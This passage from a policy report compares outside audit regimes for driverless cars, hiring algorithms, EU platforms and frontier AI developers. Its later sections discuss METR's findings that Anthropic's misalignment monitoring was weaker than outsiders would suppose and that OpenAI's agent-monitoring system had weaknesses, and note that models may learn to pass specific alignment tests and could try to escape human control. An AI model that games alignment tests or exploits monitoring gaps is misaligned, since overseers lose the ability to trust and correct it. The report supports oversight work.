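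Deaths are harder to measure than injuries. If people die at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a driverless car's rate is below r, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ 3 ÷ r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a company's driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A major software update could make some of those miles irrelevant. No approval authority could demand this evidence before sale, because a company can't collect it without putting many cars on the road.

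A fleet with a good average safety record can still have a specific fault. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases that autumn, including at least five after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that December. An independent examiner could have tested in advance whether the cars stopped for school buses, which is a basic legal duty. Nobody in Austin had been hurt, and a fleet of that size with human drivers would have passed some buses too. In January 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

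In October 2025, NHTSA opened its largest recent investigation, which covers driver-assistance software in about 2.9 million Teslas. It followed reports that cars using the software had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. A person is supposed to supervise these cars, so Waymo's results provide no evidence about them.

### Testing the case for self-certification

The best argument for self-certification is that delaying safer cars can lead to avoidable deaths. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars do cause far fewer serious injuries, each year spent waiting for approval means more people hurt, though accident reports won't list the delay as a cause. By late 2025 Waymo had some 2,500 taxis in service, more than Europe's scheme would have let it register in a year for one vehicle type. Investment and existing technology also explain part of America's lead.

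Its defenders can also argue that real roads provide the best data. The RAND calculation supports them, as does the school bus fault, which was discovered while the cars were in service. But a regulator could collect the same data by approving a small fleet first and letting it grow as results came in. California already issues permits in stages. Waymo's record also reflects the company's own caution. Cruise operated in the same city under the same federal law, which did not distinguish between the two companies before October 2023.

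The third argument is that companies will be careful because they have to pay for the harm they cause. Injured people can sue, and insurers may charge more for dangerous cars. But these pressures work only if the facts come out, and after a crash the company holds most of them. Cruise's criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA came to $2 million in total, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the business. Losing the permit did far more damage. It immediately stopped Cruise's driverless service in California, the company soon paused its cars elsewhere, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis.

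Most of Cruise's L in the earlier inequality came from the DMV, a state agency that could take its cars off the road. NHTSA had no equivalent power, because under federal self-certification it had never given Cruise an approval that it could withdraw. It could seek a recall only after identifying a safety defect or a broken standard, and there was no standard for the driving itself. The DMV needed only to conclude that the cars were unsafe or that the company had misrepresented their safety, and it acted within 22 days of the crash.

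## Hiring algorithms and large platforms: the first audit laws for algorithms

New York City and the European Union were among the first governments to require outside audits of software that screens job applicants or ranks social media posts. Such software is not life-critical in the way a driverless car is, but researchers have had time to study the results of these audits. Both laws let the audited company choose and pay the auditor.

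### How New York's bias audits work

New York's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tools each year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the tools.

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio:

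impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that considers 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

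US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. A similar law for medical AI would require a hospital to publish how many tumours its software missed, but would not require it to stop using software that missed most of them.

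### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job-seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

A missing report did not prove that an employer had broken the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the report somewhere hard to find. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its score the most weight would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.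 Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell how many of the employers without a visible report were required to post one.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This may mean the tools were fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason to keep them private. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) quotes someone who had worked for a vendor of hiring tools as saying everybody was "scared about putting anything out that's below point eight".

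Even if every auditor was honest, the public may have seen mostly the good results, because employers controlled what they published. A regulator that received every report directly from the auditor would see the bad results too.

### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This share is much higher than nine ratios in 386 because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

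Missing data made the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose the tool in the earlier example had also considered 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool had rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, and their impact ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If it had advanced them instead, women would be the most-selected group, with a selection rate of 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6. Their ratio would be 1, and the men's would be 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83.

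Gerchick and colleagues applied this test to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

The rules also let auditors use data pooled from several employers, or artificial test data when there are too few real records. Readers often couldn't tell whether an audit included any of the employer's own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, a random-number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people.

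Auditors didn't apply the formula consistently. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. The city's rules specify what to report, but they leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

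### Auditors' accounts and the city's enforcement

Groves interviewed auditors and other practitioners for a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Data & Society, an American one. The auditors found the arithmetic easy but struggled to get the data. Many employers had not recorded applicants' sex or race, and some vendors resisted sharing their data. One employer told its auditor to assume that half the applicants were men and half women, because that was roughly the split in the US population. Some auditors guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, which the law prohibits.

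The law had some benefits. Auditors told Groves that it had given them a standard test and led some clients to manage their AI more carefully in general. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters were, and the law didn't require anyone to measure that.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits. The city's hotline also misdirected 75% of the staff's test calls, so those complaints never reached the department.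 These figures come from a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's review checked the regulator's own work, and it suggests that weak audits could go unnoticed even when the department looked at them. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a bigger budget, and has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Enforcement may therefore become stricter, but as of 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

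### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines that at least about 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission decides which services meet this test, so a company can't declare itself exempt the way a New York employer can. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to its list (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

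These companies must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor checks whether they comply with the Act's rules, including those on illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. It must also judge how well they assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections. Its opinion on compliance can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

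Article 37 of the Act has three main rules to keep auditors independent:

- The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters it audits, from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it.
- It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

These rules only somewhat reduce B, the value to an auditor of keeping the client happy. An accounting firm can still sell the platform unrelated services. Ten years of fees is also a lot to lose, and the platform can replace its auditor after any yearly audit.

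The EU law is stronger than New York's in other ways. Platforms must give auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. It must publish this response along with the audit report, although it may remove confidential material. The Commission receives both documents and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

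### What the auditors concluded

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Their reports came out in late 2024, and a second round followed a year later. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) compares the opinions in the two rounds.

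| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These percentages appear to count opinions on individual obligations. A single failure makes a platform's overall opinion negative, so the results for whole platforms look much worse. In the second round, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments (Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*).

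Auditors were therefore willing to report that paying clients had broken the law, at least on some points, so a purchased audit does not always end in a pass. KPMG, one of the auditors, describes the fall in negative opinions as a steady improvement, but without back-checks nobody can tell whether the platforms improved or the auditors became more lenient.

Platforms had published a third round of reports by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library of the reports. New York has no official collection of bias audits, and some employers have replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

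### Checking procedures instead of risks

The auditors were least critical on systemic risks. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, rather than whether its conclusions were sound. For example, the Act requires a platform to assess systemic risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment.

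The auditors had a reasonable excuse, because nobody had settled what a good assessment of systemic risk looks like. Some audits filled part of the gap with compliance benchmarks that the platform itself had defined, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

The audits also varied in depth. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examines EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok, reports inconsistent methods and large differences in technical detail. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, which compares eight platforms, finds that auditors differed significantly in how they documented compliance even with the fairly simple duty to let users label posts as advertising.

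New York's audits were narrow in a different way, because they covered only sex and race. A tool that rejected older or disabled applicants could still get good results. Auditors of life-critical AI could make either mistake. They could measure one kind of error precisely and ignore the rest, or confirm that a developer has a risk procedure without checking whether the product is dangerous.

### X replaces a critical auditor

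In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had handled certain systemic-risk duties, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to withhold their opinion in such cases, since the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects the auditors also feared being contradicted later.

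The Commission was also investigating X, but X's auditor, FTI Consulting, still concluded that the company had failed to meet some of its duties on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but did not provide that assessment.

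X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Its *Independent Service Auditor’s Report* (2025) includes documents attesting that the firm met the Act's independence rules. Those rules did not stop X from replacing a critical auditor after one year.

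The reports don't include X's reason for switching, and AliExpress changed auditors in the same round. Whatever the reason, the result was the same as if X had gone auditor shopping. Outsiders could see what had happened because the Act required X to publish both audits and its response. In New York, an employer could have paid for a critical audit, left it unpublished and hired another auditor without anyone noticing.

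In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but its investigation of X's risk management was still open when Albert wrote that month.

Neither law set up a body to inspect the auditors regularly, as the PCAOB does for accountants, or to repeat a sample of their tests. The Commission's investigations could partly fill that gap, because its officials examine some of the same duties and can demand documents. If they found a breach where an auditor had reported none, the auditor's mistake would become public. But auditors say nothing about the duties the Commission is investigating, so they avoid the comparison that would best show how reliable they are.

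## Advanced AI developers: outside review by agreement

OpenAI will have to pay for a yearly audit of ChatGPT because the European Commission has listed it as a large platform. The audit will cover the service that Europeans use, not the models OpenAI uses only internally. Developers with too few European users to be listed won't need one. Bills in Congress would require audits of the most advanced models themselves. So far, outsiders have mostly examined these models with the developer's agreement and on terms it accepted.

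### Who reviews the models, and who pays

Some reviewers are commercial firms that charge the developer for their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture among the company's outside evaluators. Accenture is a consulting firm, so Anthropic presumably pays it.

The same announcement names two non-profits, METR and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. Non-profits can charge fees, so SecureBio's non-profit status doesn't show who pays for its work. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its reviews and depends on donors. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. It does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models.

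The third kind of reviewer is a taxpayer-funded government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model. In August 2024 the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. That November the two institutes published the results of a joint test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after Anthropic released it.

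The British institute has also tested newer models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions an incident that the institute reported from its tests of Claude Mythos 5. A public institute can publish an unwelcome result without risking a client's fees, but the developer still decides whether to give it access to the next model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

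Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe and explains its reasoning. In its report of 14 August 2026, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as low. It had called that risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

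METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

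If the models were safe mainly because they couldn't do enough damage, the conclusion stops holding as they improve. Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by the time the review came out.

The review was also narrow. METR had read nothing but Anthropic's internal version of the report, and its two reviews of the August report covered only the sections on misalignment and automated research. The Next Web considered the most serious disclosure to be in the section on chemical and biological weapons. For about eleven months, filters meant to stop the models from helping to build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but a reader who heard that METR had reviewed the report and agreed that risk was low might assume METR had also examined the filters.

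METR had much better access for its second review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

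METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build better models, their abilities could grow faster than the company can check them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Its main measurement used an index that combines many test scores, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

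METR needed access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report to criticize the wording of the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

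The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for research that AI speeds up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July.

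Anthropic has responded to METR before. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of the February risk report in May, because it expected Anthropic to change the public version. A reviewer with no legal power can evidently get a developer to revise a document. It is less clear whether METR could get Anthropic to delay a model.

### What Anthropic could remove

The terms differed from one METR review to the next. The lightest review was an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, which METR (2026) carried out under an unpaid agreement. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests of its own.

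| METR's review | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Information from Anthropic, and ten business days of access to the model | To review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto it or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes |
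| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | To redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

As METR gained access, its readers could see less of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An employer's auditor in New York cannot disclose this much if the employer decides not to publish.

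But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but can't do so while it is redacted. Redacting a measurement does less harm if any competent person would interpret it the same way.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, and anyone worried about a race between developers should share it. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. One way round this is to give the full report to people who can keep it confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving it to company boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, with a summary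 for the public.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies were misaligned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies redacted anything important to the conclusions.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, thinks the science can't yet support the kind of auditing people are discussing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those particular tests. Companies also don't usually make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone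 must rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. She still thinks outside groups should aim to check safety cases and compliance. If she is right, publishing the evidence matters more for AI than for company accounts, where auditors already have agreed rules to apply.

### How independent METR can be

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Critics objected to the comparison. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not.

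Part of the objection concerns personal and financial ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accounting firm would have to keep staff with close ties to a client off that client's audit. Gyges also argues that free tokens are worth money, and traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that the money was meant for METR from the start.

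METR's published conclusions are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It called a risk report far from adequate and said that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold that the company had not reported crossing. But FTI Consulting also criticised X, which was paying it, and X had a different auditor the next year. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but if Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, METR's willingness to criticise matters less. Gyges points out that METR's staff know this.

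METR has no fees to lose, so B in the earlier inequality is almost entirely future access. A group that exists to study the most advanced models has little to offer its donors if developers deny it access to them.

There are also few people to do these reviews. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models. A review by two and a half people over eleven weeks takes about 28 person-weeks and covers one question at one company. If the six companies that have promised to hire auditors all wanted a review of that size at once, METR would need 15 people, and each company would still have only one of its risks examined. The $71 million will help, but people who can do this work are scarce, and AI developers want to hire them too.

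### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR also reported in October 2026 that it had found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. That month OpenAI was in a public dispute about its employees' contact with METR.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated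 Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher whose job includes talking to METR can still break a rule about what to send it. OpenAI has good reason for such rules. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information.

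Whatever happened, the dispute is a problem for outside reviewers, because an employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed will probably say less. METR's fifteen interviews at Anthropic were useful only to the extent that interviewees felt free to answer. At Boeing, representatives who knew about the risks of MCAS did not report them to the FAA, and Congress later gave legal protection to employees who report safety problems. An agreement between a developer and a reviewer could at least specify what staff may share and how, and have someone other than the employee's manager settle disputes.

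### A proposal for better audits

The reviews of 2026 had much the same weaknesses that Brundage and colleagues had described in January, such as private contracts and evaluators who depended on the developer's permission. Developers could also influence when a review took place, what it covered and what the reviewer published.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit can be relied on. At the lower levels, the auditor depends more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, it accepts less without checking and examines the whole company, including how the company makes safety decisions. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

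They recommend that all frontier AI start at level 1, which they describe as the best of current practice. They say the leading companies should soon reach level 2, where auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible, technically or organisationally.

By these descriptions, METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 looks like level 1. The eleven weeks at Anthropic came closer to level 2 but covered only one risk, not the whole company. Neither would have reliably caught a developer that set out to deceive. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a company trying to game them. Companies have deceived auditors before, as PIP did when it hid its industrial silicone from a notified body that visited eight times.

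The levels would help readers even if no law required an audit. A hospital choosing between two models could see that one developer had let auditors into its offices and the other had filled in a questionnaire. But a level describes only how much an auditor could examine, so a developer could advertise a high level after a poor result.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include the conditions under which they remain valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Such a rule would have been useful for METR's October conclusion, which depended heavily on what the models could do in July.

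To check the auditors, they propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. Government would have the final say over its standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make auditor shopping harder, and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. They only urge people to explore alternatives to fees from the audited company.

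The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, who could all gain work if auditing expands. They also know better than most people how current reviews fall short.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, was the first joint commitment to outside checks that six of the largest companies made to the US government under this administration. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord gave no dates for these steps.

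The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

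The commitments are voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty. They include no deadline for auditors to finish any work, so a signatory could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet its commitment without ever receiving a report.

The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may have nothing settled to audit against when they start. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House calls the standards "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. Some of Europe's platform auditors had the same difficulty when they used benchmarks the platform had defined.

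Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complained in November that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Andersen had a similar double role at Enron, and the accord has no equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley rules against such roles.

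Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also called for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). According to the article's summary, a credible market would protect the public and protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

Both have a commercial interest in this. Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI audit that Desai recommends, and strict qualifications would keep out cheaper rivals. They might also keep out research groups that understand the models well but have never sought accreditation. However, Desai says audits need technical evaluators as well as professional auditors, and the gap in the accord exists regardless of who would profit from filling it.

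The accord is vague even about whether an auditor has to be paid. The December statement uses the word "hire", but Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, and METR doesn't take Anthropic's money. If Anthropic counts METR as the auditor it promised, and another signatory pays a firm to test one model for a week, both would have met the deadline.

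## Advanced AI developers: laws and bills that require audits

The White House accord is a set of promises, and no federal law requires outside audits of the most advanced AI models. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to require them. The European Union and some American states already have rules, but a developer can often satisfy them without hiring an auditor.

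### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce their "systemic risks". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act does not require outside evaluation. Companies commit to that by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which they can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

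Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to doing their own tests. The code waives this requirement if a company can show that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. It also waives it if the company searched early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

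The exception for a failed search is reasonable while there are so few evaluators. But the company runs the search, so it could make it fail by offering poor access or asking for rare qualifications. The European Commission can partly guard against this. It receives the company's safety report on each model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. An evaluation by Commission-appointed experts would be close to an assigned audit, but the Act doesn't require one at regular intervals.

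### What the states require

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability partly because of the controversy over that bill.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's use of third parties, and the company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer can meet both requirements without commissioning an audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027,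 follows much the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus forming around such frameworks. Even where the law requires no audit, these frameworks give auditors written commitments to check.

Connecticut has chosen to pilot up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. California considered a similar bill, SB 813, in 2025, but it failed. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a legal defence if someone sued over an injury their AI had caused.

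The defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, which voluntary schemes such as NHTSA's AV STEP lacked. It would also have made a certificate much more valuable, and so made developers more eager to find a lenient certifier. If a certifier's mistake led to an injury, the injured person would have found it harder to win compensation from the developer.

### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

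Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It came from a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released in June. LegiScan's record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists six sponsors from both parties and shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July.

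The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two outside checks. A large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and the company's other safeguards were good enough. Both checks would apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. That total includes later training of the same model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

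| | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use, for companies that sign | Proposed | Proposed |
| Which developers | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
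| Who picks the checker | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Rules on payment | None that takes the choice away from the developer | The developer may pay, but the fee can't depend on the result | Commerce Department to write rules on funding and conflicts of interest |
| Main question | How dangerous is the model? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the developer's safeguards adequate? |
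| Access | Enough access, information and time to test the model | Records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the audit | The same, including for continuing monitoring |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which reports to the Commission | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy | The Commerce Department and the developer together, then the public in redacted form |
| Who disciplines the checker | No dedicated body | No dedicated body | The Commerce Department, by revoking the licence |

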